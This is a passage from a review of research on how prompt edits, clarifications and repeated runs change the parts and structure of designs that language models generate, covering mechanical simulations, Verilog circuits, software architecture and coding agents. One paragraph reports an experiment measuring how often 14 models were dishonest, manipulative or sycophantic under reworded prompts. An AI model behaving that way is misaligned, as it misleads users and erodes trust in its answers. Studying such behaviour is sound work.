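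The model first reads the description and picks the simulation components it needs, such as springs or joints, from a fixed list. In the harder rigid-body tasks, the list has 25 entries, and the most complicated mechanism needs six. Leaving out a necessary component counts as a failure, but picking an extra one doesn't. The model then receives instructions for using the components it picked and writes the simulation program.

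To check the result, software turns the program into a graph and compares it with the graph of an expert's program. It counts the parts and connections, then tests whether the graphs are isomorphic, meaning that the parts can be paired so that their types and all their connections match. It then compares the values attached to each part, such as mass and stiffness. It also runs both simulations and compares the movements.

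The models were better at choosing and connecting components than at filling in values. Claude Opus 4.8 selected every necessary component in 99.4% of the tests, got the connections right in 99.2%, and passed all the checks in 91.4%. GPT-5.2 passed all the checks in 86.0%. On average, the eight best open-weight models got the connections right in 89% of tests but the values right in only 76%.

Gerstmayr and colleagues then tried six prompts for selecting components and four for writing the program, ranging from minimal guidance to explicit instructions. Success rates varied only moderately, and the researchers concluded that their procedure is insensitive to how the prompt is written.

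That conclusion covers only changes to the instructions around the task. The researchers did not change the description of the mechanism, so they did not test edits to the description, such as an engineer adding "The clinic has mains power." They also compared only average success rates, which can hide changes in individual designs.

### Why the mechanical designs may have been steadier

The tasks may explain much of the difference from the class diagrams. MecEng's description of a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging balls, gives the number of spheres, their mass and radius, the coordinates of every attachment point and the type of connection holding up each sphere, which leaves a designer almost nothing to decide. Gerstmayr and colleagues also revised the tasks several times to make them clear, and they admit that the best commercial model exposed about as many human errors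 in the tasks and reference programs as it made itself.

The closed list probably also helps, since a model can't use a vague "power module" in place of a battery if the list has no such entry. But both explanations are inferences, because the researchers did not test vaguer descriptions or let the models name their own parts.

An experiment with digital circuits supports the explanation about exactness. *VeriLadder* (Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik, 2026) used 14,385 circuits written in Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware, each paired with an instruction in English. The model Claude Haiku 5.5 made five attempts to write each circuit from the instruction alone, and software checked whether any attempt behaved the same as the original circuit. With the original instructions, at least one attempt matched for 26.1% of the circuits.

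Another model then rewrote the instructions to describe the circuits' behavior exactly. If Haiku still failed, the other model received an input for which the two circuits gave different outputs and rewrote the instructions again. The success rate rose to 78.2%. The successful rewrites were only slightly longer than the instructions they replaced, with a median of 197 tokens compared with 180.

Rajabi and colleagues next had the successful specifications reworded with different vocabulary, sentence structure or format, such as a table. The typical paraphrase changed 81% of the tokens. Haiku produced a matching circuit in at least one of five attempts for 97.2% of the 33,317 paraphrases that still stated every critical fact.

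A thorough rewording can leave a circuit's behavior unchanged if the specification is exact. We can't conclude that vague specifications are more sensitive to rewording, because Rajabi and colleagues didn't paraphrase the original instructions. A vague instruction can also produce consistent results. One such instruction was for a circuit with four inputs that outputs 1 "when the input is a multiple of 3". The original circuit added up the four inputs, but Haiku treated them as a single four-digit binary number in all five attempts. Circuits that behave the same can still have different parts, because different arrangements of logic gates can compute the same thing.

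Familiarity may also explain MecEng's steady results. Pendulums and cranks appear in many textbooks, and a model that recognizes one may not depend much on the details of the prompt. In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in programming. They altered programming tasks by adding typos, replacing words with synonyms, or paraphrasing, then compared the resulting programs with programs from the unaltered tasks. They scored similarity from 0 to 1, based on how many edits would turn one program's syntax tree into the other's.

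Typos reduced similarity the most, to about 0.3 when they affected 60% of the characters, though a prompt with that many typos is hardly readable. Similarity dropped quickly when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, then declined slowly as they replaced more. Paraphrases had a similar effect.

Stability depended heavily on the kind of task. Programs for well-known puzzles from LeetCode, a programming practice website, were the most stable. For puzzles published after the models' training, similarity fell below 0.5 only once more than half of the prompt had changed. For 22 open-ended tasks that the researchers wrote, it fell below 0.5 when only 10% had changed. A request for a refrigerator monitor is more like the open-ended tasks than the puzzles.

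The edits did not cause all of that fall. On the open-ended tasks, programs generated from the same unaltered prompt had a similarity of only 0.7, even at temperature 0. The software also chose synonyms at random from a dictionary, so some of them probably changed the meaning. Programs with different syntax trees may still do the same job. The four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old.

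In a smaller test in the same paper, Paleyes and colleagues had a model rephrase simple requests in the style of four imaginary people, then used the results as prompts. For an online bike shop's database, the versions by two software engineers led to a users table with a password field, while those by an English teacher and an astrophysicist led to one without it. Because the model could add details when rephrasing, and the researchers used only one prompt per person, the missing field could be due to the wording, the added details or chance.

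A model's output can vary too little when the design is a familiar one. *SpecLens* (2026) reports that models that write Verilog directly from a specification tend to reproduce standard designs they have learned, even when the specification explicitly asks for a local change. If a design stays the same after an engineer edits the prompt, it is therefore worth checking whether the edit required a change.

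### Differences with no edit at all

Designs also vary between runs of the same prompt. Storck, Eisenreich and Wagner (2026) measured this in *Recovering Software Architecture Intent from Historical Work Items using Generative AI*, using GPT-5.1 at a temperature of 0.01. They also fixed the seed, the number that starts the software's random choices, to make the runs as repeatable as possible.

The model had to reconstruct the architecture of two software projects from their old feature requests and task descriptions. It first drew each system with its users and the outside services it relies on. Then, with that drawing included in its prompt, it divided the system into separate units, such as a database and a web application. Ten runs for each project produced 40 diagrams, two per run.

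The researchers counted the parts and connections in each diagram and calculated the coefficient of variation of these counts, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. If the diagrams have ten parts on average, a coefficient of 10% means that the count typically differs from the average by about one.

| What the researchers counted | Project A, first step | Project A, second step | Project B, first step | Project B, second step |
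|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 6.6% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| Connections | 16.8% | 26.4% | 33.0% | 38.3% |

In the second step for Project A, half of the diagrams had five parts and half had six, so two runs of that prompt would differ in the number of parts about half the time.

Connections varied more than parts. In the first step for Project B, the diagrams had between 7 and 18 connections. Some of this variation was in notation, because the prompt did not say how to draw a request and its reply, and the model sometimes used one line and sometimes several. A measure that compares connections would count this as a change in the design, so engineers who use one should first specify how the model draws a two-way link.

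All four coefficients were higher in the second step. Storck and colleagues attribute this to the chain of prompts, in which small differences in the first drawing become part of the second prompt. That is plausible, but the diagrams in the second step were also smaller, and dividing by a smaller average raises the coefficient. For Project B, the paper's figures imply that the standard deviation of the number of parts fell from about 1.0 to about 0.85. The researchers didn't repeat the second step many times with the same first drawing, which would have shown how much of the variation came from the first step.

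MecEng gives clearer evidence that mistakes add up over several steps. In its hardest tasks, a model has to create several flexible parts and then assemble them into a machine. Claude Opus 4.8 made 82.7% of the parts correctly but only 65.4% of the machines, because one bad part was enough to make a machine fail.

Storck and colleagues acknowledge that counts also don't show which parts changed. If the refrigerator monitor lost its battery and gained a humidity sensor, it would still have 12 components. The researchers looked through the diagrams and found that the parts largely overlapped in meaning from run to run, but they did not measure the overlap.

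Their interviews with people who had worked on the projects revealed a different kind of instability. In one diagram, the model had divided the server software by which developers did the work, rather than by architecture, because the task descriptions were organized that way. This is an example of how an incidental detail in the input can determine the boundaries between components, though it did not come from a controlled comparison.

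### Repeated builds of one application

Finished software varies between runs too. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had coding agents build the same web application 90 times from one detailed specification. A coding agent is a language model that can create files, run commands and correct its own work. The application was a shared board where team members post and move cards.

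Seven builds by Claude Opus 4.6 with identical settings had 10 to 17 source files and about 790 to 1,320 lines of code. The code for the application's appearance ranged from 41 to 626 lines. But after the agent had a chance to fix any faults the evaluator reported, all seven builds scored between 38 and 42 out of 42 on a list of required functions, and a build's size did not predict its score.

Some differences in components did matter. The specification called for a SQLite database and for packaging with Docker, a tool that bundles an application so it runs on other computers. Some agents chose a version of SQLite that would not compile inside the package, while others chose one that avoided the problem. The most common fault was in Docker packaging, which failed at the first attempt in 40 of the 90 builds.

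Claude Opus 4.7 produced more reliable builds at a higher reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model deliberates before acting. When Mehta raised the setting from "High" to "xHigh", 16 of 18 builds worked perfectly at the first attempt, up from 5 of 18. The median cost rose by between 9% and 29%, depending on the other conditions.

The higher reasoning effort setting reduced the number of faults but did not make the builds more alike in structure. With no extra tools or prompts, six builds at High had 14 to 19 source files, and six at xHigh had 15 to 22. The code for appearance also varied more at xHigh than at High. An engineer who raises reasoning effort to prevent missing parts can still expect a different parts list from time to time.

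Mehta also tested adding a paragraph that asked for a polished, modern appearance, with attractive colors, smooth animations and no default styling, but did not mention any of the application's functions. Opus 4.7 at xHigh produced a perfect build at the first attempt in all six runs without the paragraph, but in only one of six with it (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.015).

The added paragraph asked for attractive colors, so a change in appearance was appropriate. Some of the new faults were also clearly linked to that request. In one build, the agent found that a decorative blur had broken card dragging. But Docker packaging failed in three of the six builds, and the request for attractive colors doesn't explain those failures.

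The evidence for a side effect is suggestive at best. Mehta ran the builds with the added paragraph several weeks after the others, and one person judged whether the functions worked. The difference was reversed with the older Opus 4.6, which produced three perfect builds out of six with the paragraph and one out of seven without it. Four of six xHigh builds were perfect with a longer prompt that included the same request for a polished appearance.

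### The missing experiment on hardware

No published study appears to have measured how adding one harmless sentence to the specification of a circuit board, a mechanical assembly or a complete system changes the number of parts in the generated design. The most closely related hardware studies address other questions.

Rajabi and colleagues come closest to testing a one-sentence edit, but their edits were meant to change the circuit. They altered one fact in a specification and checked that the new text led to a circuit with the new behavior. For example, one circuit added two numbers and output 255 whenever the sum was too large. When the specification gave the limit as 254 instead, Haiku wrote the new circuit in all five attempts. The researchers kept only edits that passed such a check, so the example shows that a small edit can have a precise effect, but it doesn't show that small edits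 usually do.

*FinHardBench* (2026) also covers intended changes. Six models had to adapt existing hardware for financial computing to 15 specification changes, with three rounds of feedback. A GPT model succeeded in 67% of its attempts at the easiest kind, changes to data formats and protocols. Only Claude managed any of the changes that required a new stage of calculation, with a success rate of 42%. A model may therefore change too little when an engineer adds a real requirement.

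*Text2CAD-Bench* (2026) reports that prompt style affects the quality of shapes generated for computer-aided design, but it leaves assemblies of several parts to future work. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) uses four language models to translate 151 plain-English descriptions into SysML, a language for modeling complete systems. It records whether each of the 604 results is valid, but a valid SysML model could still lack a necessary part, such as the battery in a refrigerator monitor.

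Circuit boards are the closest match to the monitor. *SchGen* (2026) compares short requests for a circuit diagram, which state only what the circuit should do, with detailed requests that also specify some of the components or connections. The precision of the generated connections was 71% for the short requests and 81% for the detailed ones. With a different code format for the diagrams, it was 48% and 68%. But the detailed requests contained more information about the circuit, so the comparison can't show how adding a sentence with no new information would affect the design.

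## How unstated requirements let a clarification change the design

A short request for a design leaves most decisions to the model. Suppose an engineer asks for "a controller that waters a greenhouse every morning". Either a pump that draws from a tank or a valve on a tap would satisfy the request. The engineer also hasn't said how the owner will check on the system, or whether it should skip a morning when the soil is already wet.

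The model usually doesn't ask about requirements the prompt leaves out. Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* that it fills them in with plausible defaults. They didn't measure this, but it fits the way models produce text, since the probability of each option depends on the whole prompt.

Now the engineer adds, "The greenhouse is behind a family home," without mentioning water or communications. Taps and Wi-Fi probably appear more often than pumps and cellular modems in text about home greenhouses, so the model becomes more likely to choose a valve and a Wi-Fi module. The next design may lack the pump, although no requirement has changed. If the tap is too far away, the engineer needed the pump all along but never said so. A part that the prompt only implies, like the battery in the refrigerator monitor, can disappear in the same way.

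Some evidence suggests that a prompt's wording matters more when the prompt has gaps. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compared minimal prompts, which lacked clear instructions or a list of the allowed categories, with prompts that included them. The minimal prompts gave lower and more variable scores, and the paper concludes that underspecification is a main cause of prompt sensitivity. But in tests by Errica and colleagues, adding detailed descriptions of each category made Llama 3 more sensitive to rewording.

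An engineer can't rely on disagreement between repeated runs to reveal gaps in a request. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models wrote up to 25 programs for each underspecified task. On average, these programs disagreed more than those for the fully specified versions. But on a large share of the tasks, a model chose the same reading every time, so its programs gave no hint that the description allowed another. If 20 greenhouse designs all have a pump, the engineer might wrongly conclude that the request guarantees one.

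### Why borderline parts move most

A part that appears in half of the runs is easier to dislodge than one that appears in nearly all of them. Log-odds give a convenient way to show this. The odds of a part are the probability *p* that it appears, divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

An inclusion rate of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A rate of 95% has odds of 19 and log-odds of about 2.9.

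Suppose an added sentence lowers the log-odds of several parts by 1, which divides their odds by about 2.7. The table shows the effect on parts with different starting rates. These illustrative figures come from the formula, not from an experiment with designs.

| Inclusion rate before | Inclusion rate after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 2 |
| 95% | 87% | 8 |
| 70% | 46% | 24 |
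| 50% | 27% | 23 |
| 20% | 8% | 12 |

For the part at the top of the table, which starts at 95%, the share of designs without it rises from 5% to nearly 13%, two and a half times as many. If the system would be dangerous without the part, that relative increase matters more than the 8-point fall.

A real clarification would not affect every part of the design equally. The location of the greenhouse has more to do with the modem than with the timer, so the modem's rate could fall further than the timer's, even if it started higher.

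A low temperature can hide how close a decision is, as in the earlier choice between a battery and a mains adapter. Suppose two parts each appear in about 99% of runs or more at a temperature of 0.2. Including the first scores only 0.9 higher than leaving it out, while including the second scores 3 higher. If an edit reduces each lead by 1, the first part appears in 38% of runs, while the second still appears in practically every run.

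### What models do when a prompt omits a requirement

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how models handle requirements that a prompt leaves out. They had models explain code, give travel advice and write product descriptions. For each task, they assembled 20 requirements that users might reasonably have, such as a summary at the beginning or a warning about the weather. Some requirements came from real prompts. A model suggested others, and three people helped choose which of those to keep.

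Each prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements, and the researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini answered 100 test examples with each prompt. The researchers then checked every answer against all 20 requirements, including the ten the prompt omitted. They used short programs for some checks and a model as a judge for others. A person who reviewed about 1,100 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 95.6% of them.

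Omitting a requirement lowered the share of answers that met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and by 93.1 in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases, a model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The models were this reliable for 70.7% of unstated format requirements, which are similar across many kinds of writing, but for 22.9% of conditional requirements such as the weather warning, which apply only to some inputs. If designs follow the same pattern, a model will usually include the standard parts without being told, but may leave out parts that matter only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency stop or a backup supply.

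The variation between prompts is the most relevant result for clarifications. The prompts that omitted a given requirement differed only in which other requirements they stated and in what order. The share of answers that met the omitted requirement still varied between those prompts, with an average standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. With 100 answers per prompt, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so it can't explain all of the variation. The stated requirements therefore affected how often the models met a requirement that the prompt didn't mention.

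Some of that influence was legitimate. For example, a product description that follows an instruction to write at least 1,000 characters also meets an unstated minimum of 500. The comparison with stated requirements is also a little unfair because models met those more often, and a rate near 100% has less room to vary, as the log-odds table shows.

Unstated requirements also matter when a provider updates the model. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, and found that 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points in these updates, almost twice the share for stated ones. GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48% less likely than its May version to make a product description easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for that. An engineer who reuses a saved design prompt, unedited, a few months later could lose an unrequested part in the same way.

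### Why stating everything is not enough

Stating every requirement is only a partial remedy, because a model may miss some of them when the prompt lists many. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met a requirement 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated only that one. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and Llama met 79.7%. A few of the requirements conflicted with one another, but the models met others less often for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's success rate at including analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points. Both models are now old, and current ones may do better with 19 requirements.

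The researchers then used software to search for the best selection of requirements to state. With the selected prompts, the share of all 20 requirements that Llama met was on average 3.8 points higher than with prompts that stated 19, and the selected prompts were more than 40% shorter. The gain came from leaving out instructions that were distracting or that the model followed anyway.

Vaguer descriptions sometimes help with programming too. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) lists 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 failed a problem with the original description but solved it with a less specific one. Some of these could be due to run-to-run variation, and an engineer couldn't have known in advance which details to remove.

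The engineer therefore has to find out which gaps matter, and inspecting outputs is a slow way to do it. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the number of outputs, *N*, that a developer must read to have a probability *P* of discovering an unstated requirement:

*N* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the chance that a single output reveals the problem, which is the product of the probabilities that the requirement applies, that the output violates it, and that the developer notices. Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model violates it in half of those cases, and the developer always notices. Then *q* is 0.1, and the developer must check 29 outputs for a 95% chance of finding the problem. By the same formula, if a necessary part is missing from 5% of designs, an engineer must check 59 designs for a 95% chance of seeing one without it.

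Once someone finds a decision that a prompt leaves open, specifying it seems to work, at least for that one choice. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), two models wrote programs for 40 tasks, each with a decision that the description left open. The researchers recorded the intended decision together with an input on which the two readings would give different results. The programs followed the decision on that input in all 210 attempts, even when the prompt also contained 11 unrelated rules. The rules in ordinary prose that failed had not made clear when they applied, which left that choice to the model.

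### Parts that leave no trace in the input

*Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (Grynets, Fursov and colleagues, 2026) shows which parts of deployment files a model may omit when nobody asks for them. The researchers gave GPT Codex 5.3 the code of three small web applications without the developers' deployment files. The model had one attempt per application to write its own Docker files to package each service and start them all together. Two applications worked immediately, and the third worked after the researchers corrected a version number.

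The model included every database and other supporting service that the applications needed. In one application it also identified a background program that no user ever contacts directly. It was much less successful with parts that the applications could run without:

- In 0 of 3 applications did it divide the network to keep some services apart. Every service could reach every other.
- In 0 of 3 did it use a multi-stage build, which keeps tools needed only for building the software out of the finished package.
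- In 0 of 2 did it keep the internal service closed to connections from outside, as the developers had done.
- In 0 of 2 did it replace the development web server with one suited to real users.

Grynets and colleagues attribute these omissions to missing information, not to ignorance of Docker. Code that connects one service to another is good evidence that both must exist and communicate, but code seldom indicates that a third service must be unable to reach them. The same may be true of hardware, where a description of normal operation gives a model more reason to include a sensor than a fuse.

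The counts are tiny, and the model attempted each application only once, so another attempt might have gone better or worse. The model also worked from code instead of a written specification. The researchers propose adding a short file that states such choices, for example which services must stay internal, but they didn't test it, so we don't know whether a sentence or two would have restored the missing parts.

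### One application, three wordings

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, tested clarification more directly, though they measured whether the software worked and didn't count its parts. In their benchmark, a model writes a complete program from a concise requirement based on an existing open-source project. Around 11 functional tests per task check the program's behavior, and the functional score is the share it passes.

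The researchers gave GPT-5.2 three versions of the requirement for each of 38 tasks and repeated each version three times.

| Version of the requirement | Average functional score | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.418 | |
| Clarified | 0.497 | 0.079 |
| Paraphrased | 0.492 | 0.074 |

The paraphrase in the last row gained almost as much as the clarification, so we can't conclude that the clarification helped only by filling gaps in the requirement. The original wording may have been unusually hard for GPT-5.2, in which case any rewrite might have helped. The paraphrase may also have added some information by accident. Pan and colleagues don't print the three versions, so readers can't check.

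Chance also can't be ruled out, because the researchers don't report how much the scores varied between tasks or repeats. They reran the benchmark five times with each of three models, including GPT-5.2, and the functional scores were identical every time. That would be very surprising if the models had written all 38 programs again each time, since hosted models can vary even at temperature 0. The reruns may have only repeated the tests on saved programs. Even if the output was repeatable, large changes in a few tasks could account for the whole gain.

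GPT-5.2 scored 0.02 below the best of the 16 models tested on the same benchmark, and paraphrasing the requirement raised its score by more than three times that gap. Pan and colleagues nevertheless describe the differences between versions as small.

A better test of clarification would use several paraphrases and several clarifications of each requirement, along with versions padded with uninformative sentences of similar length. If the clarified versions still did better than both the paraphrased and the padded versions, the improvement could be attributed to the added information.

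Missing information clearly mattered in one task, where GPT-5.2 had to write a library for hiding messages in other files. It scored 0.17 when the prompt didn't list the expected modules and packages, and 0.67 when it did. Most of the improvement came from names and file locations. Without the list, the model had put the code in places where the tests didn't look for it.

### A mathematical account of prompt sensitivity

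Gaps in a prompt can't be the whole explanation, because rewording affects the result even for a multiple-choice question with one correct answer, which leaves little open. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) gives a more general explanation in four steps, based on a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function near one point with a simpler one.

1. A model turns a prompt into lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers. At a given layer, call the list for the original prompt *h*₀ and the list for the reworded prompt *h*₁.
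2. Choose one possible next token, such as the letter of the correct answer, and treat the logarithm of its probability as a smooth function of the list.
3. The gradient, *g*, describes how quickly that log-probability changes as each number in the list changes. If the two lists are close together, the change in log-probability is approximately *g* · (*h*₁ − *h*₀). To calculate this, multiply each number's change by its gradient and add up the results.
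4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum can't be larger than the length of *g* times the distance between the lists:

|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

If the model represented two equivalent prompts almost identically, the right-hand side would be near zero, and the wording would hardly affect the next token. A large right-hand side allows a big effect but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the gradient is (0.3, −0.4), and the lists differ by (4, 3). The gradient has length 0.5 and the difference has length 5, so the right-hand side is 2.5, but the actual change is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.

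Liu and Chu tested this on 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank too little to compensate, so the limit rose. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, whose middle layers moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together.

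Within each family of models, those with higher limits tended to be more sensitive to prompt changes, according to an existing measure that averages the difference in correctness between pairs of prompts for the same question. In most cases, typos moved the internal lists furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then paraphrases. In nine of the 11 models, the template around a question explained more of the variation in the answer token's score than the question itself did.

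Finally, while a model was processing one prompt, they replaced its internal list with the list from the equivalent prompt. In Qwen1.5 4B, the token's log-probability differed between the two prompts by an average of 2.49 without the replacement, so one prompt made the token about 12 times as likely as the other. Replacing the list three-quarters of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 0.73, or a factor of about 2.

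That intervention is weaker support than it seems, because copying part of one computation into another should make their results more alike under almost any theory. The approximation in the third step also requires the two lists to be close, and a distance of 70 may be too large, in which case the "limit" isn't a true limit. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors.

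The contrast with the image classifier is also a problem, because Liu and Chu rescaled the classifier's lists to a standard length before measuring distances but used raw distances for the language models. The numbers inside a language model often grow from layer to layer, which would increase the distance between two prompts even if they stayed equally similar.

The account explains why an edit that preserves the meaning can still change a design, but it doesn't predict which part will disappear. It covers only the next token, whereas a parts list may contain hundreds of tokens, each dependent on the ones before. It also doesn't distinguish a harmless rewording from a clarification that should change the design, because both change the internal list.

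### Are stronger models less sensitive?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are better at recognizing that two prompts mean the same thing, and none of it comes from counting the parts in designs.

In July 2026, participants in a research training course tested 14 models with a wide range of capabilities. They rewrote a handful of prompts in 26 ways and measured how often the models were dishonest, manipulative or sycophantic (too eager to agree with the user). Wording may affect these misalignment scores quite differently from how it affects a parts list. The team found no clear overall relation between a model's capability and its sensitivity to wording. However, presenting a situation as hypothetical made models more sycophantic, and it had less effect on the more capable ones. A few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend. The experiment used only two or three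 original prompts per test and four repeats of each variation, so it could easily have missed a real relation.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction. In both the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families, paraphrasing the instruction tended to switch the verdict between failure and success more often in larger models. Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.1's verdicts more consistent but Claude Sonnet 4.6's less consistent. Sadrieh's literature review includes a similar, older result. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 performed better on average than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its performance varied more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.156 compared with 0.133.

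Other results suggest that stronger models are less sensitive to prompt changes. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, prompt changes accounted for a smaller share of the variance for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 than for most of the open-weight models. But a model can look steady simply because its success rate is high. As in the log-odds illustration, the same shift in log-odds changes a success rate of 95% less than one of 50%. Consistent with this, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports that, across 132,000 prompt variations, the prompts with the best average performance were also the most stable. To show that a stronger model is really less sensitive, researchers would have to compare it with a weaker one on tasks where both succeed about equally often.

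The details a prompt leaves open may matter as much as the model. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether four models would protect a living being or an object first, and found no statistically reliable change in their decisions across 262 paraphrases that had passed a check for equivalent meaning. Each paraphrase had to keep the setting, the numbers and both options in their original order, so the models had few gaps to fill. The study didn't test vaguer versions, which might have produced less consistent decisions.

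Stronger models seem better at guessing what a user left out. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, o3-mini reliably met 44.7% of the unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3 70B. A model that guesses well will omit fewer necessary parts from a first draft. But its guesses still depend on the rest of the prompt, so when the engineer adds a sentence about something else, the model may drop a necessary part it had included before.

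## What happens when a prompt states something the answer already satisfied

An engineer who likes a design may try to protect it by writing some of its features into the prompt. If every design for the refrigerator monitor already has a temperature sensor, the instruction "Include a temperature sensor" adds no requirement and should not change the other parts. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) added self-evident constraints of this kind to mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, and models failed many tasks that they had just solved without them.

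### Turning a correct answer into instructions

The test has four steps.

1. Give the model a task, and keep the task only if the answer is correct.
2. Describe features of that answer as instructions. An answer with 18 sentences, for example, could lead to "Write at least 18 full sentences".
3. Add five of these instructions to the original prompt in random order, one each about length, keywords, style, method and structure.
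4. Run the model again and check the new answer.

Qi and colleagues tested 21 models, all at temperature 0, on 1,000 mathematics problems, 1,200 questions that require combining several facts, and just over 300 programming tasks. Short programs measured features such as length, and the model Qwen3-32B described the method, style and structure.

Their measure, SustainScore, is the share of the solved tasks that the model solves again with the constraints:

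SustainScore = average of *J*(*M*(*x* + *C*)) over all tasks *x* in *X*succ

Here *C* is the set of constraints for task *x*, and *M*(*x* + *C*) is the model's output when it receives both. *J* is 1 if that output is correct and 0 if it isn't. *X*succ is the set of tasks the model solved without constraints. Suppose a model solves 8 of 10 tasks without constraints, then solves 6 of those 8 with them. Its SustainScore is 6/8, or 75%. The two tasks it failed at first don't count, even if the constraints would have helped it solve them.

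### Which tasks suffered

The table gives the SustainScores of six of the 21 models.

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-fact questions | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 73.0% | 86.6% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
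| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

Claude and GPT-4.1 mini had similar scores on ordinary benchmarks, which would not have predicted the gap between them in code. Each solved 77.1% of the programming tasks without constraints, and they scored 93.5% and 90.9% on a standard test of instruction following.

A program can fail this test even if its logic is correct. In one published example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to write a C function, with a specified name, that determines whether two closed intervals overlap. One constraint required function or variable names to include "close". The model wrote the correct logic but put "close" into the function's name, so any test that called the function by its specified name would fail. Using "close" in a variable name instead would have satisfied the constraint without changing the function's name.

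In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up the crabs belonging to three people. It correctly worked out that they had 40, 36 and 46, then gave the total as 86 instead of 122. (Leaving out the 36 gives 86.)

Qi and colleagues inspected 50 failures by hand and sorted them into two types. In a reasoning error, the model reaches a wrong result. In an output specification error, the core solution is right, but the output breaks a format rule or is incomplete. For example, a program might handle ordinary inputs but not unusual ones. The researchers don't report how many failures involved incomplete output, so we can't tell how often a self-evident constraint led to an omission.

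On mathematics, models that write out their reasoning first made fewer reasoning errors than models that answer directly, but more output specification errors. This fits *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which found that step-by-step reasoning can make models worse at following instructions.

### One constraint compared with five

Adding five instructions changes a prompt much more than adding a single sentence about a temperature sensor. Qi and colleagues also tested each type of constraint alone on the smaller models. The last column of the next table shows the average scores of the 15 smaller models in the main experiment, where the models received all five constraints together.

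| Task | Length | Keyword | Style | Method | Structure | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 89.0% | 89.6% | 90.4% | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| Multi-fact questions | 70.1% | 73.2% | 74.2% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 68.4% |
| Code | 73.9% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 86.9% | 87.4% | 63.9% |

In mathematics, models failed almost as often with one constraint as with five. In code, the type of constraint mattered much more. Keyword constraints were the most damaging, perhaps partly because they led models to rename functions.

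The researchers also varied the number of required keywords from 1 to 16 on mathematics problems. Most of the drop in solved problems came with the first five keywords. On average, the models satisfied more than 94% of the keyword constraints but still solved only 84% of the problems they had solved without them. So finding the temperature sensor in a design's new parts list does not show that the other parts are still there.

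Telling the model to put correctness before the constraints barely helped. Across six models, the average score on mathematics rose from 89.4% to 89.9%.

### How many tasks would have failed anyway

Qi and colleagues kept a task if the model solved it once, and some of those successes were probably luck. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 40. It solves about 80 in the first run. Given the same 80 prompts again, it solves the 60 easy tasks and about 10 of the other 20. Its SustainScore is then about 87.5% (70/80), even without an added constraint.

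The researchers don't report rerunning the unmodified prompts, and the same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature 0. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why. Computers round the results of long sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference can change which one scores higher.

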